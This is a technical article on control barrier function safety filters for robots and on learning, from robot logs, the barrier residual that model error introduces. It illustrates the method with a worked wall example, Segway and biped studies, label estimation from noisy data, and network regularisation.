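# Learning the effect of model error on barrier functions from robot data

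## How safety filters work and how model error breaks them

A safety filter is software that sits between a robot's ordinary controller and its motors. It passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces each unsafe command with the closest safe one. Engineers use safety filters to keep cars in their lanes, drones clear of obstacles and balancing robots upright, without redesigning the controller that performs the task. Many filters use a barrier function, a quantity computed from the robot's position and motion that is non-negative exactly when the robot is safe.

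To keep that quantity above zero, the filter must predict how each command will change it. It uses equations of motion, which are never quite right because a payload changes the mass, joints have friction, and motors give less torque than specified. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, proposed correcting the prediction with data. They run the robot, compare the barrier function's actual rate of change with the predicted one, train a neural network on the difference, add the network to the filter, and repeat.

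### State, input and safe set

A robot's state, x, is the list of numbers that, together with the commands, determines what it does next: positions, angles, speeds. The input, u, is whatever the controller can set, such as a motor voltage or a commanded velocity. The theory covers robots whose equations of motion have the control-affine form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where the dot means rate of change in time. The term f(x) describes how the state drifts when the input is zero, and g(x) how strongly the input pushes on it. The input enters linearly, so doubling a voltage doubles its effect. The filter's arithmetic depends on this.

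The safe set is the set of states the robot must stay in, written as all x with h(x) ≥ 0, where h is the barrier function. For a robot at distance x from a wall, h = x will do. A Segway, a platform balancing on two wheels, needs a limit on tilt. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe one that must stay within π/12 radians, or 15 degrees, of upright. Taylor and colleagues combined tilt and tilt rate in one function:

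h = ½(θ_max² − (θ − θ_e)² − c·θ̇²)

Here θ is the tilt, θ_e the tilt at which the machine balances, θ_max the largest lean allowed, and c a weight on the tilt rate. The safe set is an ellipse, so the Segway may lean far or tip quickly, but not both at once.

### The barrier condition

In control theory, a set is invariant if every motion that starts inside it stays inside. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo proved that a set with a smooth edge is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere on that edge, where h = 0. This condition determines whether a given controller is safe, but it offers little help in designing one because it places no requirement on motion in the interior. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere is too strict, since the robot could then never move closer to the wall.

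The modern condition, whose history Ames and colleagues trace, is

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. A function h for which some input always satisfies the inequality is a control barrier function. The usual choice of α is a straight line, α(h) = γh with a constant γ > 0, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on robot navigation, uses it throughout. For the straight line the proof of invariance is short. If ḣ ≥ −γh at every moment, then h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), and an exponential that starts non-negative never becomes negative.

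Outside the safe set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and the same inequality forces h to rise. Ames and colleagues point out that the filter therefore drives the robot back toward the set after noise or modelling error has pushed it out. This holds only to the extent that the ḣ used in the condition matches the true ḣ.

### The filter as an optimisation

Suppose the ordinary controller asks for an input u_des. At each instant the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

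minimise ½‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side of the constraint is ḣ, expanded using the chain rule. Because the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very fast. On the Segway that Ames and colleagues describe, a small onboard computer took 0.4 milliseconds on average to solve one.

With one constraint and no limits on the input, the filter's output has an explicit formula. If u_des satisfies the constraint, the filter returns it. Otherwise, the filter adds just enough input to satisfy the constraint, in the direction that raises h most per unit of effort. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) derives the safe speed for a simulated Segway driving at a wall as the smaller of the desired speed and γ times the remaining distance.

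If the filter's output jumps as the state changes, the equations of motion may have no well-defined solution. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the output of such a quadratic program is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state.

### When the input acts only on acceleration

The constraint is useful only if the input u appears in it, and for a limit on position it usually does not. The first derivative of position is velocity, which motors cannot change instantly because they produce forces, and forces produce accelerations. The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before u appears. Position limits on a force-driven robot have relative degree two.

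The standard repair is an exponential barrier. In place of h one uses

h_e = ḣ + α_e·h

with a constant α_e > 0, and the filter enforces ḣ_e ≥ −α(h_e). Since h_e already contains a velocity, its derivative contains an acceleration, and with it the input. For a cart with ẍ = u and h = x, h_e = ẋ + α_e·x and ḣ_e = u + α_e·ẋ. The protection then works in two stages. The filter keeps h_e ≥ 0, and h_e ≥ 0 is the same statement as ḣ ≥ −α_e·h, which keeps h ≥ 0.

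The robot must start with h_e ≥ 0 as well as h ≥ 0, so α_e must be at least −ḣ/h at the initial moment. For example, a cart one metre from the wall and moving towards it at 3 m/s needs an α_e of at least 3 per second. The Segway ellipse avoids the extra step because it already includes the tilt rate.

Another way around the problem is to filter velocity commands, which many robots already accept, and leave the forces to a lower-level controller. *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) sets out when such a robot can be treated as if its velocity always matched the command (ẋ = u). Any mismatch between commanded and actual velocity is treated as a disturbance, and the set the robot provably stays in grows accordingly. The lower-level controller must also be fast. Molnar and colleagues proved safety for the case where its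 tracking error decays at a rate faster than γ. In their simulation of a point robot passing two obstacles, the robot stayed clear of them when γ was 0.1 or 0.2 per second, but not when it was 0.5 or 1.

### Where model error enters

The designer never has f and g themselves. What the designer has is a nominal model, ẋ = f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u, with estimated masses, lengths and motor constants. Adding and subtracting the nominal model gives the true motion as

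ẋ = f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u + [f(x) − f̂(x)] + [g(x) − ĝ(x)]u

Multiplying through by ∇h(x) turns this into a statement about the barrier function:

ḣ = (nominal prediction) + b(x) + a(x)·u

where b(x) = ∇h·(f − f̂) is the error that is present whatever the input, and a(x) = ∇h·(g − ĝ) is the error in the input's effect. Both are errors in a single rate of change, however many numbers the state contains. Under a particular controller u = k(x) they add up to the barrier residual,

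δ(x) = b(x) + a(x)·k(x)

which is the true rate of change of h minus the predicted one. Papers also call it the projected disturbance.

The filter guarantees only that the prediction is at least −α(h). The truth is therefore

ḣ ≥ −α(h) + δ

A positive residual is harmless slack. A negative one eats into the condition, and at the edge of the safe set, where α(h) = 0, it can carry the robot straight out. (Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*, print this inequality with a minus sign before δ, but their own definition of δ gives the plus.)

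The Segway shows where the two terms, b and a, come from. In the model that Molnar and colleagues use, the frame weighs 44.8 kg, its centre of mass is 16.9 cm from the wheel axle, and the motors together produce about 2.5 newton-metres of torque per volt. At 15 degrees from balance, gravity tips the frame with a torque of about 19 newton-metres. If the real frame is 15 per cent heavier, with its centre of mass in the same place, that torque grows by nearly 3 newton-metres, and the motors need more than one extra volt to match the increase. Mass also enters the inertia, which divides both the motor torque and the gravitational torque, so an error in mass affects both b and a. An error in the torque constant changes only the torque per volt, so it affects only a.

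For the elliptical barrier, the residual is −c·θ̇ times the error in the predicted tilt acceleration. The residual is negative when the Segway is falling outwards and speeding up faster than the model predicts, which is when a negative residual is most dangerous. Taylor and colleagues changed the mass and electrical parameters of a simulated Segway by up to 15 per cent but left the old values in the filter, and the barrier function dropped below zero twice.

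Newer and more complex robots have the same problem. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a humanoid whose links were 20 per cent heavier than in its controller's model, and had its hands trace circles that would pass through its own torso. About half of the collisions in the unfiltered motion still happened with either a standard barrier filter on joint velocities or exponential barriers on accelerations. Changing α did not help either filter. These results reflect ordinary tracking lag as well as mass error. The physical robot also had a mass error, though a smaller one: it weighed 102 kg on a scale and 96 kg in its model.

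Correcting the residual can help only if the real robot can be kept safe, so Taylor and colleagues assume that a barrier function valid for the nominal model is also valid for the real robot. In practice, this means the real robot must still be able to influence h as the model can. A motor that is weaker than expected meets this assumption if the controller can apply more voltage, but a dead motor does not.

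### The wall example

The smallest case that shows the whole problem is a robot on a line at distance x from a wall, in metres, with h = x. Its input is a commanded velocity, and the nominal model is ẋ = u. The true robot obeys

ẋ = 0.8u − 0.3

Its drive delivers 80 per cent of the commanded speed, and a slope carries it towards the wall at 0.3 m/s. The residual is the difference, −0.2u − 0.3, so a = −0.2 and b = −0.3.

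Take α(h) = 2h and a desired speed of −2 m/s, straight at the wall. The nominal filter requires u ≥ −2x. Beyond one metre the desired speed satisfies this and passes through. Within one metre the filter commands u = −2x, and if the model were right the robot would slow down smoothly and never quite arrive. In fact it moves according to

ẋ = 0.8(−2x) − 0.3 = −1.6x − 0.3

| Distance x (m) | Command u (m/s) | True velocity (m/s) | Lowest velocity allowed, −2x (m/s) | Residual δ (m/s) |
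|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −1.9 | −4 | +0.1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1.9 | −2 | +0.1 |
| 0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| −0.1875 | +0.375 | 0 | +0.375 | −0.375 |

More than 0.75 m from the wall, the weak drive makes the robot slower than predicted, so the error is on the safe side. Closer in, the slope outweighs the weak drive, and the true motion breaks the barrier condition even though the predicted motion always satisfies it. A robot that starts two metres away reaches the wall after about 1.7 seconds, still moving at 0.3 m/s. If the wall is only a line on the floor, the robot crosses it and settles 18.75 cm past it, where −1.6x − 0.3 = 0. There the filter commands 0.375 m/s back towards the line, which is just enough to hold the true robot still.

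Retuning α can reduce the overshoot but not eliminate it. With α(h) = γh, the robot settles 0.375/γ metres past the wall, which is 3.75 cm for γ = 10 and above zero for any finite γ. A larger γ also makes the robot brake later and harder, which the tracking condition of Molnar and colleagues rules out when the lower-level controller is slow. The overshoot is still bounded, and it grows in a known way with the largest residual. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020) call this property projection-to-state safety in *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*.

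A designer who knows a bound on the size of the residual can keep the original safe set by subtracting that bound from the prediction everywhere, but this over-corrects wherever the actual error is smaller or helpful. In the wall example, a margin of 0.375 m/s is just enough, and a cautious guess of 1 m/s stops the robot 31 cm short. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues learn a correction that varies with the state to avoid this excess caution. For comparison, they tested a fixed margin on a simulated two-legged robot crossing stepping stones. The robot stayed safe but walked with harsh foot strikes and an over-bent torso.

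## Choosing what the network should learn

A correction that varies with the state has to come from a function fitted to data. The designer must decide whether that function outputs the error in the robot's whole motion or only the barrier residual, and whether to learn the input's effect separately. These decisions determine how many quantities the network must learn, how varied the robot's commands must be, and how long a fitted network stays valid.

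### The whole motion or only the barrier

The full model error e is the true rate of change of the state minus the rate given by the nominal model. With n state variables and m inputs, it contains n(m + 1) unknown functions of the state. On a mechanical robot, half of these are zero because the rate of change of position is velocity by definition, so only the accelerations can be wrong. A Segway rolling in a straight line has one input and two accelerations, one for its horizontal position and one for its tilt, which leaves four unknown functions. The barrier residual ∇h·e contains only m + 1 unknown functions, b and the m entries of a, so the Segway has two.

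Learning e in full gives a model that can be used with any barrier. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) flew a 38-gram quadrotor past two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. Each obstacle has its own barrier function, the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the square of the required clearance, but both use the same learned model. The filter uses the chain rule to calculate how the learned error affects each barrier, so a new obstacle needs no new training. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (2025) takes the same approach. A full model can also predict the robot's next state. Pan and colleagues train theirs by comparing predicted states with measured ones, which avoids differentiating noisy measurements to obtain training targets.

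A barrier residual is specific to one barrier, but it depends on h only through the gradient ∇h. Moving the wall in the wall example by a metre changes h but not the gradient, so a and b stay at −0.2 and −0.3. Putting the wall on the robot's other side reverses the gradient, which flips the signs of a and b. For a round obstacle, the gradient points away from the centre, so the residual changes whenever the obstacle moves.

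One remedy is to give the network the barrier's parameters as extra inputs. Choi, Castañeda and colleagues did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2020) for RABBIT, a two-legged robot, in simulations of it walking over randomly spaced stepping stones. Their network receives the robot's state and the minimum length of the next step. In training, that length averaged 35 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, so stones spaced very differently would be outside the network's training data.

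The argument for learning only the residual is that the fit then concentrates on the error that affects safety. A network fitted to the Segway's whole motion must also reproduce errors in horizontal acceleration, which have no effect on a tilt barrier. Taylor and colleagues introduced projection-to-state safety because a disturbance can be easier to describe by its effect on ḣ than by its effect on every state. A bound on that one effect also supports a stronger guarantee about where the robot will stay. Pan and colleagues instead bound the error in all components of the motion by one common number, and acknowledge that this bound may be too cautious in some directions.

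Learning residuals reduces the number of outputs, but each output is still a function of the whole state, so the robot must still visit the states where the filter will need the correction. This reduction also shrinks with every added constraint. Choi and colleagues learn corrections for five constraints at once: one for stability, two for foot placement and two for the contact force on the ground. With four motors, each constraint needs five outputs, which makes 25. Learning the five joint accelerations of such a robot standing on one foot would also require 25 outputs. Learning residuals therefore requires fewer outputs only when there are fewer constraints than accelerations.

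### How the idea came from stability control

Learning only the error in one derivative began in work on stability. A Lyapunov function, V, measures how far a system is from its target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V keeps falling fast enough, the system converges to the target. V is a control Lyapunov function if, in every state, some input makes V fall at the required rate. A controller can find such an input by solving a quadratic program, as a safety filter does.

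Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, wrote the true derivative as

V̇ = (nominal prediction) + b(x) + a(x)·u

and trained one network for a and another for b. They tested the method on a simulated Segway whose parameters differed from the model's by up to 10 per cent. The uncorrected model-based controller failed to follow a planned tilt trajectory. After 20 runs, the corrected controller followed it better than the simple feedback controller from which the learning had started.

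The paper proposed barrier functions as a next step and noted that existing work on learning with barriers modelled the full state dynamics. A poster on the same method, *A Control Lyapunov Function Approach to Episodic Learning*, lists barriers, walking robots and hardware tests as future work. Taylor and colleagues took up barriers later that year. The derivation is the same with the barrier function h in place of the Lyapunov function V, except that the inequality is reversed, because V must fall at least at a given rate while h must not fall too fast.

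Using a barrier function instead of a Lyapunov function also eases a numerical difficulty. ∇V is zero at the target, so a shrinks as the system approaches it, and a small absolute error in the network becomes a large relative one. Taylor and colleagues therefore let their controller relax the stability condition near the planned trajectory. A barrier function's gradient is, by definition, nonzero on the edge of the safe set, where the barrier condition is strictest. However, the part of the gradient through which the input acts can still be zero there. On the Segway's elliptical barrier, ∂h/∂θ̇ = −cθ̇, so the motor voltage has no influence on ḣ when the tilt rate is zero.

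### Many pairs fit the same log

The split form learns a(x) and b(x) separately. These functions describe the robot, not the controller, so if both are accurate, the filter can predict the effect of commands the robot has never tried, and data from different controllers can go into one training set.

A log records only the sum b + a·u. If one fixed controller produced the log, each state x always appears with the same command u = k(x), so a change in b can cancel any change in a. Taylor and colleagues describe the fitting problem as underdetermined for this reason. Different pairs (a, b) can reach a similar training error, and some of them are wrong for commands outside the data.

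In the wall example, the nominal filter commands u = −2x whenever the robot is within a metre of the wall. The log there shows a residual of 0.4x − 0.3. For any constant s, the pair

a = s, b = −0.3 + (0.4 + 2s)x

reproduces it exactly, since s·(−2x) cancels the 2sx in b. The true pair is the case s = −0.2. At the wall α(h) = 0, so the corrected filter requires (1 + a)u + b ≥ 0, and the command depends on which pair the training happened to find.

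| Learned a | Learned b | Command at the wall (m/s) | True velocity there (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.3 + 0.4x | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 + 1.4x | 0.2 | −0.14 |
| −1.5 | −0.3 − 2.6x | −2 | −1.9 |

All four pairs have zero training error. The second and third still let the robot drift through the wall, though more slowly than the uncorrected 0.3 m/s. The fourth is far worse than no correction. With a = −1.5, the factor 1 + a is negative, so the filter treats a command towards the wall as one that moves the robot away. The desired speed of −2 m/s then satisfies the constraint, and the filter leaves it unchanged. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues warn that a fit with low training loss can perform badly in this way once it is part of the controller.

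An engineer who already knew that a and b were constants could recover both from this log, because u changes along it and only s = −0.2 makes b constant. A flexible network isn't restricted to constants, so it can vary b to compensate for any error in a.

### How much the commands must vary

The direct solution is to try different commands at the same state. Half a metre from the wall, a command of −1 m/s gives a residual of −0.1 and a command of −0.5 m/s gives −0.2. Solving the two resulting equations gives a = −0.2 and b = −0.3.

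With m inputs, each state has m + 1 unknowns, so the robot must try m + 1 commands. The vectors (u, 1), formed by appending a 1 to each command u, must be linearly independent. For one input, this means two different commands. For two inputs, it means three commands that do not lie on a line when plotted as points in the plane.

A robot never returns to exactly the same state, so in practice the commands come from neighbouring states. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty*, worked out what this costs. They assume that the model error changes at no more than a known rate from one state to the next. If the data contain m + 1 independent vectors (u, 1) anywhere, the set of model errors consistent with the data is bounded at every state. That bound can be very large far from the data. The set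 is small only where suitably varied commands lie close by. (The paper goes on to choose commands that are safe for every error in the set.)

The commands must also differ enough for their effect to stand out from measurement noise. Suppose each measured residual in the wall example may be wrong by up to 0.05 m/s. Two commands 0.5 m/s apart then determine a to within 0.2, but two commands 0.05 m/s apart determine it only to within 2, which leaves open the possibility that 1 + a is negative.

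Training on more varied inputs than the condition requires may improve the controller little. Taylor and colleagues simulated an inverted pendulum whose motor loses up to three quarters of its effect near the upright position. They sampled its angle and speed on a fine grid and applied either two or six torques at each grid point. The resulting controllers performed almost identically. However, a simulation can place the pendulum at every grid point, while a real machine has to reach those states by itself.

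A Segway comes fairly close to this ideal. It has one input, so two voltages near each state are enough. It also passes through similar tilts and tilt rates many times as it hovers around its balance point, and its feedback controller can correct a modest disturbance. In the Lyapunov experiments, Taylor and colleagues added random noise of up to 20 per cent of the controller's output during the first ten runs, then reduced it steadily to zero over the next ten. If the noise is scaled to the command at each moment, its weakness is that it disappears wherever the command is zero, which in the wall example is exactly at the wall.

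Varied data are much harder to collect from a walking robot. AMBER-3M, the robot that Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues used, has four motors, so each neighbourhood of states needs five suitably different combinations of torques. It also has five joint angles, and no motor drives the one at the standing foot, so the robot cannot stand still and correct itself. It must complete each step to stay upright. This requires a well-defined pattern of torques, and a random change may put the swinging foot in the wrong place. The team judged that collecting such varied data was infeasible without damaging the robot. Choi and colleagues did learn the split form for a similar robot, with random noise added to its commands, but they did so in simulation, where falls cause no damage.

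### Learning the sum instead

The merged form avoids the identification problem because it does not separate a from b. The network learns the barrier residual δ(x) as a single function of the state, for the controller k that produced the data. The logged data are enough to determine this function at the states the robot has visited, without exploratory noise. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues chose the merged form for AMBER-3M and estimated the residual separately for each barrier.

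The drawback is that the residual changes with the controller. Adding the learned residual to the filter changes its commands from k to k′, which changes the true residual by a(x)·(k′(x) − k(x)). In the wall example, the network learns −0.3 + 0.4x. The corrected filter then commands 0.3 m/s at the wall, where the old one commanded zero, and the true residual there moves from −0.3 to −0.36, leaving an error of −0.06 m/s. If the learned residual also holds just beyond the line, the robot now settles 3 cm past it, compared with almost 19 cm before. Reducing the error further takes another episode with the new controller.

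The merged form therefore works best when a is small or the correction changes the commands only a little. A slope contributes only to b, so one fit would remove its effect entirely. A weak motor contributes to a, and its effect on the residual shifts with every update. The split form avoids this shift, but a wrong a can reverse the filter's response (see the last row of the table above). The merged form is safer when the robot cannot vary its commands.

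This choice still has to be made when the network learns the whole motion. Pan and colleagues use a model that treats the input's effect as known and learns an error that depends only on the state. If the quadrotor's motors were weaker than modeled, the network would have to represent the missing thrust as a function of the state, as the pair with a = 0 does in the wall example. Their system retrains about twice a second on recent data and allows the error to change over time, which would absorb part of the resulting shift.

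### Position limits need only one differentiation

Barriers on position might seem to make learning harder, because the input appears only in their second derivative. On a mechanical robot, however, the model error appears only there too. Let q be the robot's positions and joint angles, and let h depend on q alone. Then

ḣ = ∇h·q̇

ḧ = ∇h·q̈ + (terms in q and q̇ only)

The first line contains no mass, friction or motor constant. It follows from geometry and holds for the real robot as well as for the model. Model error enters through q̈, which appears only in the second line. For the exponential barrier h_e = ḣ + α_e·h, the residual is therefore

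δ = ∇h·(true q̈ − predicted q̈)

and the terms containing α_e cancel. If the wall robot were a cart with nominal model ẍ = u and true motion ẍ = 0.8u − 0.3, its residual would be −0.2u − 0.3 for every value of α_e. A designer who has learned a and b can change α_e without learning them again.

Choi and colleagues point out that the computer can calculate h and ḣ by formula from measured positions and velocities, so it needs numerical differentiation only to get ḧ from ḣ. Each numerical differentiation amplifies sensor noise. If the sensors measure only positions, the computer must also estimate the velocities, by differentiation or with a filter.

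A network for the whole motion loses this advantage if it can also correct the rates of change of the positions. Pan and colleagues' constraint then contains the derivative of the network with respect to the state, which they compute by automatic differentiation. Fixing the corrections to those rates at zero, which is correct for a mechanical robot, would remove this derivative from the constraint.

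The table compares the options for a walking robot like AMBER-3M, with five joint angles, four motors and two barriers.

| What the network learns | Outputs | Data needed | Refit when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole motion, with the input's effect | 25 | Varied commands near each state | The robot changes |
| Whole motion, taking the input's effect as known | 5 | Ordinary logs | The robot changes, or the controller does and the assumed input effect is wrong |
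| Barrier residual, split form | 10 | Varied commands near each state | The robot or a barrier's gradient changes |
| Barrier residual, merged form | 2 | Logs from the current controller | The robot, a barrier's gradient or the controller changes |

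## Turning robot logs into training data and fitting the network

The split form and the merged form both start from a log of times, states and inputs from a run of the robot. A few calculations turn each sample into a label, which estimates the barrier residual at that moment, and a regression fits the network to the labels. Errors in the labels matter because the residual is a small difference between two larger rates.

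### From a log to labels

Taylor and colleagues and Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues follow nearly the same steps:

1. Run the robot with the current controller, which computes an input at each sample and holds it until the next one.
2. Compute h from each logged state.
3. Smooth the sequence of h values and differentiate it numerically to estimate ḣ.
4. Subtract the nominal model's prediction of ḣ for the same state and input.
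5. Fit the network to the differences.

Suppose the robot in the wall example logs its position 100 times a second while braking, and three successive readings are 51.1, 50.0 and 48.9 cm. The outer two differ by 2.2 cm over 0.02 seconds, so ḣ is about −1.1 m/s. The command at the middle reading was −1 m/s, which is also the nominal prediction for ḣ, so the label is −0.1 m/s. An error of 1 mm in either outer reading would change this label by 0.05 m/s, half its size.

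The controller holds each command until the next reading, so the difference between the outer readings covers two commands, one before the middle reading and one after it. Pairing the label with only the later command causes an error of 0.4 times the change between the two commands. Smooth braking changes the command by about 0.02 m/s per sample, so the error hardly matters. Random exploratory commands that jump by 0.5 m/s at every sample cause errors of 0.2 m/s. Holding each exploratory command for several samples and differentiating only within that period avoids the problem.

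### Noise and bias in the derivative

The calculation above is a central difference:

ḣ(t) ≈ [h(t + Δt) − h(t − Δt)] / (2Δt)

If each value of h has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two values has an error with standard deviation √2·σ. Dividing by 2Δt gives label noise of σ/(√2·Δt). With σ = 1 mm, this is 0.071 m/s at 100 samples a second and 0.71 m/s at 1,000. The true residual half a metre from the wall is only −0.1 m/s. *A Taxonomy of Numerical Differentiation Methods* (Komarov, van Breugel and Kutz, 2025) ranks finite differences among the worst choices for real data, though beginners often use them by default.

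Using readings further apart reduces the noise but adds bias, because the result is the average rate over the interval rather than the rate at its centre. If the readings are taken a time H before and after the sample, the bias is about H²/6 times the third derivative of h. The table gives both errors for the wall robot half a metre out, with σ = 1 mm.

| Half-width H (ms) | Noise in the label (m/s) | Bias in the label (m/s) |
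|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | below 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.071 | below 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.004 | 0.019 |

The best half-width here is about 100 ms. Fast logging is still useful if the calculation uses all the readings. A straight line fitted to every reading in a 0.1-second window has a slope error of 0.0095 m/s at 100 samples a second and 0.0034 m/s at 1,000. Using only the two end readings gives an error of 0.014 m/s at either rate. *Numerical differentiation*, a comparison of local and global methods, recommends Savitzky–Golay filtering for this reason. The filter fits a low-order polynomial to a moving window of readings.

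Bias is worst where the motion changes abruptly, as it does when a safety filter starts to intervene. The wall robot begins to brake one metre from the wall, where the true residual is +0.1 m/s. A central difference with a half-width of 100 ms estimates the residual there as +0.17 m/s, which errs on the unsafe side. Most of this error comes from comparing an average rate with an instantaneous prediction. Averaging the nominal prediction over the same 0.2 seconds changes the estimate to +0.08 m/s.

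Training on predicted states, as Pan and colleagues do, achieves a similar match, because each prediction covers the whole interval between two measurements. It also handles irregular gaps between samples. It doesn't remove the noise, because over one short interval the prediction error is the interval's length times the error in a finite-difference label. On their physical quadrotor, the state estimates were noisy, so the network's output was too. They smoothed the output with a Kalman filter, which blends each new reading with a prediction from earlier ones.

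The right amount of smoothing depends on the noise. *Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019) compared central differences with and without Savitzky–Golay smoothing over 35 samples, and the unsmoothed version gave better velocities when the data were fairly clean. On a real robot the true derivative is unknown, so *Numerical differentiation of noisy data* (2020) chooses the settings by minimising a loss that uses one parameter to balance closeness to the readings against smoothness of the derivative.

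Komarov and colleagues recommend Kalman smoothing when a model of the system is available. The smoother passes through the log forwards and then backwards, so each estimate uses readings from before and after it. Using the nominal model in the smoother is risky for residual learning, because weighting that model too heavily pulls the estimated ḣ towards the nominal prediction and erases the difference the network should learn. A generic model, such as nearly constant acceleration, avoids this.

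### Delays and foot impacts

A smoother that runs live can use only past readings, so its output lags behind the motion. Half a metre from the wall, the robot's speed is changing at 1.76 m/s², so a lag of 50 ms shifts the label from −0.1 to about −0.19 m/s. Training happens after the run, when later readings are available, so a symmetric or forward-backward smoother can avoid the lag.

*Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) avoids differentiating measurements by taking its labels from an extended state observer, a simulated copy of the drone that runs alongside the real one and has an extra variable for the unknown disturbance. The observer continually adjusts that variable to reduce the gap between the simulated and measured positions. When the observer's gains are set in the usual way, by one bandwidth ω, the estimate lags a slowly changing disturbance by about 3/ω, or 0.1 seconds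 for ω = 30 per second. The observer reduces noise but adds delay, much as a live smoother does.

Motors also respond late. If the wall robot's drive lagged its commands by 50 ms, the label half a metre out would again be about −0.19 m/s, but the robot really would be moving that much faster than predicted. The label is correct for the merged form as long as the controller stays the same, but it is misleading for the split form, because the residual now depends on the previous command as well as the current one. In the bipedal simulations of Choi and colleagues, the motors had a time constant of 4 ms during evaluation, and the time step in training was 10 ms. With those values, the average torque over one step would miss over a third of a sudden change. One remedy is to pair each label with the command that was acting at the time. Zhang and colleagues give their network the thrust command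 from the previous sample, which is 20 ms old at their control rate.

A walking robot's log also contains jumps. When a foot lands, the joint velocities change almost instantly, and the standing and swinging legs exchange roles. An exponential barrier contains a velocity, so it jumps too. If an impact changes the barrier by 0.5 m/s between two samples at 1,000 samples a second, the central differences at the samples on either side of the jump are both about 250 m/s². Smoothing across the impact spreads this error over many samples. The log should therefore be cut at each impact, each piece smoothed separately, and the labels next to the cut discarded.

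### The regression

For the split form, the training problem is to choose networks â and b̂ that minimise

(1/N) Σ ℓ( p_i + b̂(x_i) + â(x_i)·u_i , ḣ_i )

where N is the number of samples, p_i is the nominal prediction for sample i, ḣ_i is the estimate from the log, and ℓ is a loss that grows with the gap between its two arguments. For the merged form, δ̂(x_i) replaces the two learned terms. If the loss depends only on the gap, subtracting p_i from ḣ_i beforehand gives the same result.

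Taylor et al. and Csomay-Shanklin et al. minimise the mean absolute error, which the latter chose because it is robust to outliers. Absolute error pulls the fit towards the median of the labels at each state, whereas squared error pulls it towards their mean. Suppose 100 labels near one state should all be −0.1 m/s, but the position estimate jumps by 5 cm during the log. At 1,000 samples a second, the jump adds 25 m/s to two of the labels. The median stays at −0.1 m/s, but the mean becomes +0.4 m/s, which would make the filter treat the robot as safer than the model predicts.

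The same robustness can hide real events. If a wheel slips in two samples out of 100, the slip has little effect on the median, just as a sensor fault would. It is safer to remove known faults first and then inspect the largest remaining errors than to rely on the loss alone.

Choi and colleagues use squared errors in a reinforcement learning reward, which is the negative weighted sum of these errors over all the constraints, minus a penalty if the robot fails. Zhang and colleagues also use squared errors, with labels that their observer has already smoothed.

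The networks are small. For the simulated Segway, Taylor and colleagues used one hidden layer of 200 units for each of a and b, which gives about 1,200 adjustable parameters per network with four state variables as input. For the physical Segway, they used two hidden layers of 50 units, or about 2,850 parameters per network. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues also used two layers of 50, with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' network has only about 900 parameters. Small networks suit this work because the filter may have to evaluate them 1,000 times a second, as on AMBER-3M, and because the samples from a few short runs contain far less information than the same number of independent samples would.

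### Limiting how steep the network can be

Training controls a network's output only near the data. Far from the data, the output can rise or fall sharply, and the corrected filter may well take the robot into those regions. A common precaution is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in its input.

Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, brought this technique to drone landing, where air pushed down by the rotors rebounds from the ground and disturbs the drone. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix W. This can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most s(W), the matrix's largest singular value, and a ReLU never stretches it further. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is therefore at most the product of the s(W) of its layers. Spectral normalisation rescales every matrix during training. For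 a network with k matrices and a chosen limit L, it replaces each W with

L^(1/k) · W / s(W)

so that the product is exactly L. *Neural-Swarm* (2020), on drones flying close together, applies the rescaling after every training step.

The output at a distance d from a training point can then differ from the output at that point by at most L·d. Shi and colleagues' training flights covered vertical speeds between −1 and 1 m/s. They compared networks with and without normalisation at descent speeds of up to 2 m/s, and the normalised network's output varied much more smoothly. In flight, the network without normalisation sometimes produced unexpected commands that led to a crash.

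The limit also restricts what the network can learn. Within a metre of the wall, the wall robot's residual is 0.4x − 0.3, which has a slope of 0.4. With L = 0.2, the best fit over that metre gives −0.2 m/s at the wall instead of −0.3. This error is on the unsafe side, at the most important point. With L = 0.4, the network can match the residual exactly, and its output 10 cm beyond the wall must still lie between −0.34 and −0.26 m/s.

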